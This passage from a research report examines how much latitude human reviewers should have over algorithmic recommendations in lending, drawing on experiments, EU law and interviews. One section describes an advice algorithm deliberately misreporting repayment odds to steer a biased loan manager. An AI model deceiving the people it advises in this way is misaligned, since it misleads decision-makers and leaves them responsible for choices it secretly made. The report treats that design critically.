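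The finding is only plausible, because an intervention also passes the test if advisers assign it at random and it helps or harms whoever receives it. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind can never settle the question alone. With 20 interventions on the list, one or two might also pass by chance. The historical risk scores were unavailable, so the researchers used other data about the students instead.

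The advisers' written comments make the estimate more believable. They mention money troubles, career plans and life events that students had told the advisers about but that were not in any database. The advisers also had time to learn these things, as there were about ten meetings per student in the programme, far more contact than bail judges had with defendants.

### Admissions officers and a score chosen by chance

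In the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, an applicant's chance of admission rose steadily with the score shown to the officer. Someone who had only those records might conclude that officers relied heavily on the score.

The experiment randomly assigned which of two models' scores officers saw, so it could test whether the scores affected admissions. When the models disagreed, by an average of about two steps on the ten-step scale, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants if they saw the higher score and 4.0% if they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance ($p=0.21$), and it didn't grow consistently when the models disagreed by more. Strong applicants got both high scores and offers of admission because both depended on the same application, so the link between scores and offers doesn't show that officers followed the scores.

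Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Since only 4% of applicants get in, one extra point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment therefore shows that officers did not copy the score, but the score may still have had a modest influence.

Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have taken it seriously while treating a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The difference matters when applying the result elsewhere, because officers who took the score seriously might follow it closely if it fell from 8 to 2.

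The university also presented the score to admissions officers as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no recommendation to admit or reject. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges changed their bail decisions when the state attached a recommendation to risk ratings they already had. The admissions models predicted what the university's officers would have decided in earlier years, not how the student would do, so an officer who overrode the score was departing from her colleagues' past habits.

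### When clients prefer advice from a person

In the settings discussed so far, the reviewer's decision took effect whether or not the person concerned agreed with it. But an investment adviser's client can ignore the advice, so accurate advice is of little use if the client doesn't trust it.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering customers investments in personal loans. They trained an AI on seven facts about each loan, such as its size, interest rate and purpose. 27 of the bank's advisers each judged ten past loans, first alone and again after seeing the AI's estimate of the risk. The advisers had the final say and earned €10 if their recommendation on a randomly chosen loan was correct.

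The bankers saw the same seven facts as the AI, so they had no private information about the borrowers. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were about 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance ($p=0.23$). By a rough calculation, for every 100 recommendations they corrected 13 or 14 errors and changed 16 or 17 right answers to wrong ones. Their overrides were therefore right close to half the time, which is roughly what one would expect from people working with the same facts. There were too few bankers to rule out a real loss of several percentage points in accuracy.

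The researchers then recruited customers in two branches. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and decided once before getting advice and once after. At least one in ten customers would be paid according to one of their decisions. The researchers randomly told each customer that the advice came from an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker.

The AI and the bankers gave identical advice on four of the ten loans. On these, customers' final decisions agreed with the advice 79.2% of the time when a banker worked with the AI, and 68.3% when the AI worked alone. The gap remained when Yang and colleagues included all ten loans and adjusted for differences in the advice. It was larger for riskier loans.

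Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew that an AI had been involved, so they don't seem to have reasoned that a banker and an AI together would give better advice than one alone. A further online experiment suggested that people followed the advice because of emotional trust in the adviser, and gave no sign that they expected it to be more accurate.

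In this case the extra trust helped customers, because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. If the advice had been bad, the trust would have cost them money. An adviser who reassures people without improving the advice makes them follow it whether it is good or bad, so a bank should check that the advice is good before counting the trust as a benefit.

The experiment is also better evidence for involving a person than for giving that person latitude. All the bankers could override the AI, so nobody knows whether customers would have trusted a banker who could only confirm the AI's advice. The benefit hardly applies to an ordinary loan decision, since an applicant can't disregard a rejection.

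### Information, feedback and incentives compared

The evidence from four of these settings and from the bank is enough to judge, at least roughly, whether overrides helped, but the evidence from advising and admissions is not, because neither study had a way to determine which decisions were right.

| Setting | What reviewers knew that the algorithm didn't | What happened when they departed from it |
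|---|---|---|
| Child welfare hotline | The call, and correct records during the fault | They caught many scores that were too low |
| Restaurant inspection | Local conditions | They visited restaurants with fewer violations |
| Hiring | Impressions of applicants | Managers with more exceptions had shorter-staying workers |
| New car parts | Suppliers' knowledge of early sales | Higher profit |
| Older car parts | Little beyond the sales record | Lower profit |
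| Investment advice | Nothing about the loans | No clear change in accuracy |

Inspectors and hiring managers had extra information, but it wasn't enough. It was general knowledge or a personal impression, which is easy to apply to the wrong cases. By contrast, a hotline worker who reads about earlier investigations, or a buyer who hears from a supplier that a new part keeps failing, has a specific fact about the case at hand. The hospital letter in the loan example is another such fact.

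Reviewers got poor feedback in almost all of these settings. Inspectors saw violations only at the restaurants they visited, and managers saw only how long the people they hired stayed. The car parts buyers could in principle track the parts they had chosen to keep, but the retailer turned over its stock only about once a year, so it took a buyer a long time to tell whether a part was selling slowly or had stopped selling. The college advisers could learn more, since the same students kept coming back. With better feedback, inspectors might have learned to drop their rule about older restaurants, but none of these studies varied the feedback.

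Incentives are the hardest to compare. The bankers' €10 rewarded only accuracy, and their overrides still didn't help, so wanting to be right can't make up for a lack of information. Inspectors had a reason to find the worst restaurants first, because a complaint about one they had missed meant extra work without extra pay, but they still preferred their own lists. Hotline workers had to ask a supervisor before overriding, which should have discouraged overrides, yet they declined a third of the investigations that were supposed to be mandatory. A conflict of interest doesn't explain the result well in any of these three cases. The loan officers in Zhejiang had a much stronger reason to override for their own benefit, because their bonuses depended partly on how many loans they approved.

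## What the law requires and what credit reviewers report

A lender in the European Union must consider the law, as well as profit and accuracy, when it sets its officers' decision latitude. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives applicants some protection against decisions that no person has influenced. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require that someone be able to override an AI system that assesses people's creditworthiness.

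### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if it is necessary for a contract with them, or if a law authorises it. When the organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A lender can therefore involve a loan officer before the decision, so that Article 22 doesn't apply, or afterwards, when a refused applicant asks for a review.

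An officer's signature alone doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority, quotes guidelines under which an organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatic results without any actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

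The confirm-only officer who reads the hospital letter but must still sign the rejection would fail this test. An officer with full authority who accepts every recommendation after a glance at the file might fail it too.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU applied Article 22 of the GDPR to credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked Schufa, Germany's main credit bureau, to explain her score. Schufa said that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant might have nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender often doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

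*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) takes the judgment to mean that a lender's own process is also solely automated if its employee draws strongly on the system's output. This extension is reasonable, but the case was about the bureau's score.

The Court did not define "strongly", and a lender can't determine how strongly its officers rely on a score by counting overrides. Suppose a bank's officers refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. They may be following the score, or they might have refused anyway because of the debts that lowered it. The bank could tell which only by hiding the score from officers in a random sample of cases.

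Applicants also need to know enough to object. Züger and colleagues cite a later judgment (C-203/22) that requires an organisation to explain its procedure so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. The man with the hospital letter could then learn that his two missed payments had counted against him, and would know to mention the letter.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness. Under the current human oversight rule, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article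 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For credit decisions, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that an overseer be able to intervene, so a bank could comply even if its overseer never reversed a decision. A person does not have to review every loan application. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

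A limit on adjustments is harder to reconcile with the article, because an officer who can move an applicant by only one risk grade can't reverse most rejections. But the Act gives the power to reverse results to whoever the bank assigns to oversight, so a bank could arguably limit its front-line officers as long as a senior analyst could reverse any result.

Article 14 of the AI Act warns of automation bias but doesn't mention algorithm aversion. Evidence from bail courts and restaurant inspections suggests that overriding good recommendations can be as serious a problem. A bank could meet every requirement in Article 14 while its officers' overrides made its decisions worse. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly finds that both laws fall short on the qualitative side of oversight.

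Leaseurope, a leasing trade federation, notes that these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes credit scoring. One stated reason is that technical standards were delayed. A system already in use on 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private bank that installs a scoring system before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14 for that system.

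### Traffic lights in German banks

Züger and colleagues, most of them at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, studied how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. After reviewing published material, they held a roundtable with 13 experts, including people from banks, credit bureaus and consumer groups. They then interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and staff from Schufa and the financial regulator. They used the answers to map who does what in a loan decision and what influences them.

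The bank's system combines its own data on the applicant with an outside credit score, usually Schufa's, and shows a traffic light. On green, the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and on red she should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so a risk analyst reviews the application using additional criteria and decides largely independently of the system.

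The researchers' two accounts differ on how much latitude advisers have. The conference paper reports that advisers and analysts both have a mandate to override recommendations, but that analysts have a greater one. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a later article by two of the researchers, says that advisers have no authority when the data are clear and make decisions only in exceptional cases. The accounts are compatible if an adviser can't turn a red light green but can take an unusual application out of the system. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. He hadn't thought the bank could offer them one until a colleague told him to process the application manually.

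An analyst who decides a yellow case has no recommendation to override. In McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, this is an advantage, because she can't be blamed for ignoring advice she never received. But Lu and Zhang's results suggest that her judgment would be more useful in unusual cases than in borderline ones like these.

An unusual application can easily get a red light instead. Another adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily have covered the gap, but the system would always reject him because the bank's data showed no income. Nothing in those data would have looked uncertain, so someone had to hear about the severance pay and realise that it changed the case.

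Applicants in a branch can explain their circumstances to an adviser, but an online applicant may have nobody to tell. One banking expert complained that online forms often have no free-text field, so applicants can't explain circumstances that the form doesn't ask about. The bank then misses soft information that could have been useful.

Bank employees also use their latitude against applicants. An adviser said that colleagues in the credit department sometimes turn down a business customer because another customer in the same sector once defaulted. A financial researcher had heard a bank's representative say that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, although everything looked good. The bank will never find out whether that feeling was right, because it only observes repayment on the loans it grants (the selective labels problem).

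### What limits reviewers, according to the interviews

Züger and colleagues list decision latitude among the factors that affect the quality of a risk analyst's decisions. They found that analysts had a lot of latitude, comparable to what they would have in a fresh assessment of the financial data. They warn that latitude doesn't guarantee better decisions and say that banks should design it deliberately.

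One obstacle was that reviewers often didn't understand the system. Staff who worked closely with it called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules that management had set. Some experts in the lending process greatly overestimated what it could do. HIIG points out that this could lead employees to accept recommendations uncritically or to question them too much. For example, an officer who believes that the system learns from past loans may assume that it already accounts for severance pay, when nobody has written a rule for it.

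If the bank's rules are entirely hand-written, the AI Act might not apply to them, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The credit bureau's score could still fall under the Act. The GDPR covers automated decisions whether or not they use AI.

The interviews also suggest that bonuses and fear of mistakes affect how reviewers use their latitude. A reviewer whose promotion depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose promotion depends on how much she lends. A reviewer who faces serious consequences for a wrong decision may examine a case longer but be less willing to depart from the recommendation. Both predictions agree with the theory and with the records from Zhejiang, but the interviews can't show how large the effects are.

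We also can't tell from the interviews whether German banks make better decisions because people are involved. Züger and colleagues had no repayment records, and they write that a comparison with full automation was beyond the scope of their study. The story of the parents on leave ends with the loan being possible, so we don't know whether they repaid it. Interviewees may also remember exceptions that went well more readily than ones that didn't. One risk expert insisted that "people make the decisions", but this could describe both an analyst who reassesses every case and one who nearly always confirms the rating.

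Similarly, a law can require that an analyst be able to reverse a rejection, but we can't learn from the law how many of her reversals will be right.

### Authority that reviewers can't or don't use

In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The paper examines the gap between formal and real authority. It collects cases in which organisations put a person in charge of an automated system and the person had little effect, but it does not interpret the law.

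Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm at Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that got different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a program that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices, which staff were supposed to review. According to the EDPS, in theory staff had the power and understanding to override the program, but managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review. Giving staff more latitude on paper would probably not have helped, because many weren't using the latitude they already had.

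The EDPS draws on work by Sterz and colleagues to set out four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, real freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers lacked at least the freedom to override, while targets distorted the intentions of the Robodebt staff. Article 14 covers the first two conditions fairly well. It can't ensure the other two, because a bank's managers can discourage overrides without changing the software.

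EDPS recommends that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations presume that the system is making the decisions and apply safeguards accordingly. This is close to the reasoning in the Schufa case, though EDPS presents it as good practice. In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) adds that riskier uses need more formal and robust oversight.

The paper's cases are examples of failure, and several come from press reports. They are good evidence that formal authority can have very little practical effect, but they don't show how often this happens or whether it happens at a bank with well-paid analysts and a manual route for exceptions.

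### Green's objection and the case for a human decision

Ben Green, who ran the risk-assessment experiments with Chen, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so he thinks the policies legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them. An agency can adopt a faulty system by promising that a reviewer will catch its mistakes, and can then blame the reviewer for the mistakes that get through.

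The loan officers in the first example made more wrong decisions than their model alone would have, yet the lender could truthfully say that a person with full authority had reviewed every application.

The EDPS makes a similar point about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers expected doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations. The EDPS warns that relying on people in this way can lead organisations to neglect testing and improving the system.

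Green's claim about what people can do is too broad if it covers every kind of reviewer, since the hotline workers in Allegheny County and the loan evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment are counterexamples. Other evidence supports him, including the Commission's experiment with banking and human resources professionals. His argument is strongest as a claim about the burden of proof. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. Private banks have no equivalent public approval process, so a regulator would have to ask for the evidence instead.

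Others defend a human decision for reasons besides accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), which Züger and colleagues summarise, distinguishes nine roles that a person can have in an automated process, and correcting errors is only one of them. A person may also be there to justify a decision, to protect the dignity of whoever it affects, or to be accountable for it. But Crootof and colleagues warn that a badly designed combination of people and machines can have the weaknesses of both.

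Contestability is probably the strongest of these reasons in lending. The man with the hospital letter needs someone who can listen to his explanation and change the result. Automation can make it easier for him to object, but a fixed set of data fields can't account for a reason nobody anticipated. This argument supports full authority for the person who hears his complaint. It doesn't require an officer to review every application before the bank decides, since the bank could give him that hearing after a rejection, although some people with good explanations won't ask for one.

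The argument from dignity is that no one should be refused something as important as a home loan without another person considering their situation. If that's right, a careful review has value even when it doesn't change the decision. A signature from an officer who hasn't read the file has no such value, and could be worse than an openly automated rejection if it leads the applicant to believe someone considered their case.

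Accountability also requires real latitude. An officer can fairly answer for a decision only if she had the time, information and authority to make a different one. Otherwise she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure she couldn't have prevented. Züger and colleagues likewise argue that reviewers shouldn't be liable if they lack the means to influence the outcome.

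These arguments don't depend on people being more accurate than the algorithm, so lower accuracy doesn't refute them. But if human review leads to four fewer correct decisions in every 100 applications, some of the added errors may be rejections of applicants who would have repaid and whom the algorithm would have approved.

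## Designing latitude so that review corrects errors

A lender that keeps human review still has to decide which applications its officers see, when they see the model's recommendation and how far they may depart from it. A good choice leads officers to overturn more wrong recommendations or fewer right ones, but many choices improve one and worsen the other. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can check a diagnosis without waiting years, as they would for a loan to mature.

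### Choosing which cases people review

A reviewer adds information only if she can tell apart cases that look the same to the model. Alur and his co-authors turned this idea into a test, described in Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They sort cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome. For a group $S$, every such model $f$ must satisfy

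$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),Y\mid X\in S)|\le\alpha,$$

where $X$ stands for the model's inputs, $Y$ for the outcome and $\alpha$ for a small number. If a reviewer's judgments still predict outcomes within the group, she knows or notices something that those models miss.

A lender could select applicants whom all its models rate as about 70% likely to repay, and have officers mark each one as good or bad. If 80% of the "good" applicants repay and only 60% of the "bad" ones do, the officers have added information. But the lender has to lend to both groups to find this out.

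Alur and colleagues applied the test to 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading models and three radiologists checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the models. But all eight models gave a positive result for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, and the radiologists could partly distinguish which of these patients had a collapsed lung.

That doesn't mean the radiologists should have overruled the models. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the models were right 106 times. Two of the radiologists were right 107 times and the third 97 times.

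Their opinions were still informative. Of the patients whom one of the more accurate radiologists said had the condition, 79% did, compared with 49% of those he said didn't. That gap could change the best decision if missing an illness is much more or less harmful than a false alarm. Alur and colleagues therefore use the expert's opinion as an input to the final prediction instead of letting it replace the prediction. A lender could do the same with a loan officer's rating, which would let the officer influence the result without authority to override it.

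The "true" diagnoses in this test were the majority view of five other radiologists, who may make some of the same mistakes as the three radiologists. On the other hand, the three saw only the X-rays, and a doctor who had examined the patient might have added more.

A simpler rule is to send officers the cases where the model is least certain, much as the German banks do with yellow lights, but these may not be the lender's closest decisions. A model is least certain when it gives an applicant a 50% chance of repaying. A lender that breaks even at 80% should usually refuse that applicant, and its closest decisions are the ones near 80%. Lu and Zhang's results also give reason to doubt that officers are good at borderline cases.

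This kind of routing can also disadvantage some groups. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026) that models are often less certain about people under-represented in past lending data. Suppose a lender withholds uncertain predictions and leaves those applications to officers, and this happens to 10% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants. Minority applicants are then three times as likely to wait for a manual review and to have the decision depend on which officer they get, even if every officer is fair.

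Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the United Kingdom's Equality Act. They prefer showing officers the uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag, though they say it's unclear whether the flag improves decisions. Because their credit case is hypothetical, it illustrates how the harm could arise but can't measure its size.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the recommendation

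An officer who has to record her own decision before seeing the model's recommendation can't just copy it. The lender also gets a record of her initial decision, which loan records usually lack, so it can measure how often she abandons a correct judgment after seeing the recommendation. But she may defend her initial decision when the model is right.

In the experiment reported in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were more accurate than those who saw the advice together with the clinical information. Physicians who received no advice were the least accurate. The researchers had participants think aloud and found that those who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly. These physicians were also better at telling correct from incorrect advice.

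In a randomised experiment with 240 trainee teachers, forming a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation made participants less susceptible to misleading advice (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). But half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. When a model is right in 80% or 90% of cases, resisting its advice more often means rejecting a correct recommendation.

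In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's results agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start did only marginally better than those who saw them later, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also followed its mistakes. For critical or life-threatening findings, when they saw the results made little difference to how much the AI influenced them.

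The effect of judging first may also depend on how difficult the case is. In an experiment described in *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Diagnosing first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on hard ones. The researchers think the doctors resisted being contradicted by the AI because it threatened their professional identity. Results with members of the public are also mixed. Green and Chen found that judging first improved performance, but *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls the overall effect of the order "not entirely clear".

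Judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion adds a modest amount of time. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of medical diagnosis, clinicians took 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI's opinion first and 688 when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers removed six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the second figure rose to 723 seconds. At that rate, a loan officer who judged first would get through about 87 files in the time she now needs for 100. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they judged first.

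Judging first is a good choice when officers have information of their own and are roughly as accurate as the model. If the model is much more accurate, officers' attachment to their first answers could introduce more errors than the careful reading prevents. In that case, the lender could ask for a first judgment on a random sample of files, just to measure how officers respond to the recommendation.

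### Advice only when it is likely to help

Reconsidering a decision takes effort, and an officer who often gets useless advice may stop reading it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, designed an algorithm that learns when a particular person tends to be wrong and when she tends to accept advice. In simplified form, a recommendation that contradicts her is worth giving if

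$$a\,(p_M-p_R)>c,$$

where $a$ is the chance that she accepts it, $p_M$ and $p_R$ are the chances that the model and the reviewer are right, and $c$ is the cost of making her reconsider.

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right, the officer has a 60% chance, and the burden of reconsidering is equivalent to losing 0.05 of a correct decision. Advice that she accepts 60% of the time adds 0.18 correct decisions on average, so the model should give it. If she accepts it only 10% of the time, the gain falls to 0.03, which is less than the burden, and the model should withhold it. The algorithm also withholds any recommendation that she is more likely to reject than accept.

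One drawback is that a stubborn officer gets no advice on the applicants she most often misjudges. A lender would do better to send those applications to someone else. The researchers also tested the algorithm only on simulated people, who can't get annoyed or suspicious when it withholds advice.

Real people reacted differently to missing advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice on all eight. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when it was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two.

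Among participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% accepted the AI's final advice if it had sometimes withheld advice earlier, compared with 38.2% if it never had. Among the other participants, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have found occasional advice less tiring than constant advice.

Accepting advice didn't necessarily improve decisions, because each problem had two equally good answers and the AI often recommended switching from one to the other. The group with constant advice also got two such suggestions in place of the missing advice, which may have irritated people who had already chosen well. Because the advice was always sound, it's unclear whether the self-rated experts would have accepted more bad advice too. The result is a reason to test selective advice on loan officers.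 A similar trial, listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), was designed to compare AI thresholds fitted to each person with a single rule for everyone, among 200 to 300 loan officers, underwriters and processors.

### When advice becomes steering

An algorithm that predicts how an officer will respond can also manipulate her. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes choosing advice that is both accurate and persuasive enough to be worth giving. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, ask what happens if the algorithm is also allowed to change the advice to steer her toward a particular decision.

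In one example, a loan manager underestimates high chances of repayment by acting on the square root of the odds the algorithm reports. If an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1, and the algorithm reports this accurately, the manager treats the odds as 2 to 1, or 67%. If the algorithm reports 94% instead, or about 16 to 1, he treats the odds as about 4 to 1 and makes the right decision.

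This works as long as the manager keeps his bias and knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't, as Xu and Dean assume in their basic model. But suppose an unbiased colleague covers for him and hears a rumour that halves the applicant's odds of repaying. She sees the algorithm's false report of 94%, lowers it to 89% and approves the loan. With an accurate report, she would have reached the correct figure of 67%, which is well below the lender's break-even rate, and rejected the loan.

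The manager could also find out that the algorithm is designed to influence him. Xu and Dean show that if he then responds strategically, the algorithm can credibly give him only a range, such as "between 70% and 90%", which is less informative than an honest estimate.

Steering also leaves the manager responsible for decisions that the algorithm effectively makes. A lender can avoid this by withholding some recommendations, telling officers the rule for withholding them, and never altering the estimates it does show. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested more open methods. It estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right in each case, and either displayed the estimate or used it to adapt the process. These methods reduced excessive trust in the AI without making people trust it too little.

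### Caps, written reasons and second approval

A cap on adjustments prevents the largest corrections as well as the largest mistakes. In the slider experiment, suppliers recorded comments about the customer more often when they departed far from the model, so a tight cap would have blocked many of the departures most likely to rest on a specific fact.

A one-grade cap has a similar problem, because it applies however convincing a hospital letter is. Caps make more sense for amounts. The Zhejiang officers often granted far larger credit lines than the AI had suggested. Limiting each line to twice the AI's suggestion would have reduced the loss from any one default, but also some of the profit from borrowers who repaid.

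A written reason lets the lender check whether an override rests on a fact the model lacked. It can verify "in hospital in March and April, letter on file", but not "seems reliable". In Zhejiang, decisions were more profitable when comments explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow. This doesn't prove that asking for reasons improves decisions, since an officer who already has a good reason has more to write.

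The form can discourage good overrides, as McLaughlin and Spiess's theory predicts for any added burden of overriding. A lender could reduce this effect by also asking for a one-sentence explanation on a random sample of confirmed recommendations. Officers could then no longer count on avoiding paperwork by confirming, and their explanations would show whether they had read the file.

Second approval works best if the second person forms an independent view. *Beyond AI advice* simulates a rule of this kind with more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, including medical images, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. A person and an AI each judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving one person the AI's advice.

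The gain came from how people handled disagreement. The AI and the person initially disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, with the AI right in 21 and the person right in 13. People who got the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. By a rough calculation, they settled 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly. The independent second person settled about 21 correctly.

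Following the AI every time would also have produced 21 correct decisions, so on these averages the rule is about as accurate as the AI alone. It is most useful to an organisation that needs a person to be responsible for every decision, or whose reviewers are about as accurate as its model. For 1,000 applications, a lender would need around 340 second assessments to get about 45 more decisions right than with ordinary advice, or seven to eight assessments for each additional correct decision.

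A supervisor who signs off on overrides usually sees the recommendation and the officer's argument before forming a view, so her judgment isn't independent. She also sees only the overrides that officers propose, so she can block a bad one but can't correct a case where the officer should have proposed an override and didn't.

### Checking one officer's approvals

Suppose an officer approves 200 applicants whom the model rejected, and 166 of them repay. Their repayment rate is 83%, which is above the 80% break-even rate for a lender that earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default. Her overrides earn $166,000 and lose $136,000, a net gain of $30,000.

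With only 200 loans, this could easily be luck. The usual 95% interval for her underlying repayment rate is

$$0.83\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.83\times0.17}{200}}\approx0.83\pm0.05,$$

or about 78% to 88%. At 78%, another 200 approvals like these would lose $20,000 on average, and at 88% they would earn $80,000. The interval includes the break-even rate, so her record doesn't settle whether she adds value.

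If her rate stayed at 83%, she would need about 600 such approvals before the interval excluded 80%. At 200 a year, that would take three years, plus the time the loans take to mature, and the lender may have replaced its model by then.

When the lender compares many officers, some will also look better or worse than the rest by chance. Among 40 officers who all have a true rate of exactly 80%, about one will have an interval entirely above 80%, and about one will have an interval entirely below it. Differences in skill can be real, as they were among the bail judges, but the lender should check them against later loans before changing anyone's latitude.

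Written reasons can make a small record more informative. Say the officer cited a document for 150 of her approvals and a good impression for the other 50. If 135 of the first group repaid (90%) and 31 of the second (62%), the total is still 166 out of 200. But the interval is now about 85% to 95% for documented overrides and about 49% to 75% for impressions. The lender should let her keep overriding on documents and stop her overriding on impressions. It has to choose these categories before looking at repayment, because if it tries enough categories, some will look good or bad by chance.

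### Sampling the loans she would have refused

The same officer also refuses 200 applicants the model approved. If 70% of them would have repaid, her refusals saved the lender $100,000. If 90% would have repaid, they cost it $100,000. With the $30,000 from her approvals included, her latitude earns the lender $130,000 in the first case and loses it $70,000 in the second. The lender can't tell which case is true from her approvals alone.

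The lender can't infer how the 200 would have behaved from applicants whom both the officer and the model approved, because something about the 200 made her refuse them. To find out, it has to approve a random sample of the applicants the model approves, whatever she decides. It could have her record a decision on every application the model approves, then draw one in ten at random and follow the model on those. If a manager picked the sample instead, he might choose the refusals that looked safest, and the results would make her look too strict.

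Suppose the lender draws 1,000 applications in this way, and the officer would have refused 100 of them. Nothing changes for the other 900. If 70 of the 100 extra loans are repaid, the test costs $50,000, and the interval of roughly 61% to 79% is just narrow enough to support her refusals. If 90 are repaid, the lender earns $50,000 and learns that she was turning away good customers.

A smaller difference costs more to detect. If the true repayment rate is 78%, each extra loan loses only $100 on average, but the lender would need about 1,650 of them to tell 78% from 80%, for a total cost of $165,000. The lender might reasonably stop earlier, since the reviewer's refusals would be saving very little.

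A default harms the borrower as well as the lender. The lender should remove suspected fraud and clearly unaffordable loans before the draw, though the results then won't cover those cases. A bank in the EU would also have to ensure that its automated approvals comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

The lender doesn't have to reject anyone at random, and doing so would reveal nothing about repayment. When the officer approves an applicant the model rejected, the lender sees whether the loan is repaid. Her latitude makes no difference where she and the model agree, so these approvals and the sampled refusals are enough to estimate the full value of her latitude compared with using the model alone.

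### Testing oversight before relying on it

Regulators could ask for this kind of evidence before they accept a reviewer as a safeguard. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, proposed this while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. He wanted the Act to require, for every high-risk use, a test comparing outcomes with and without human oversight, and to limit or prohibit oversight that failed to prevent harm or made it worse.

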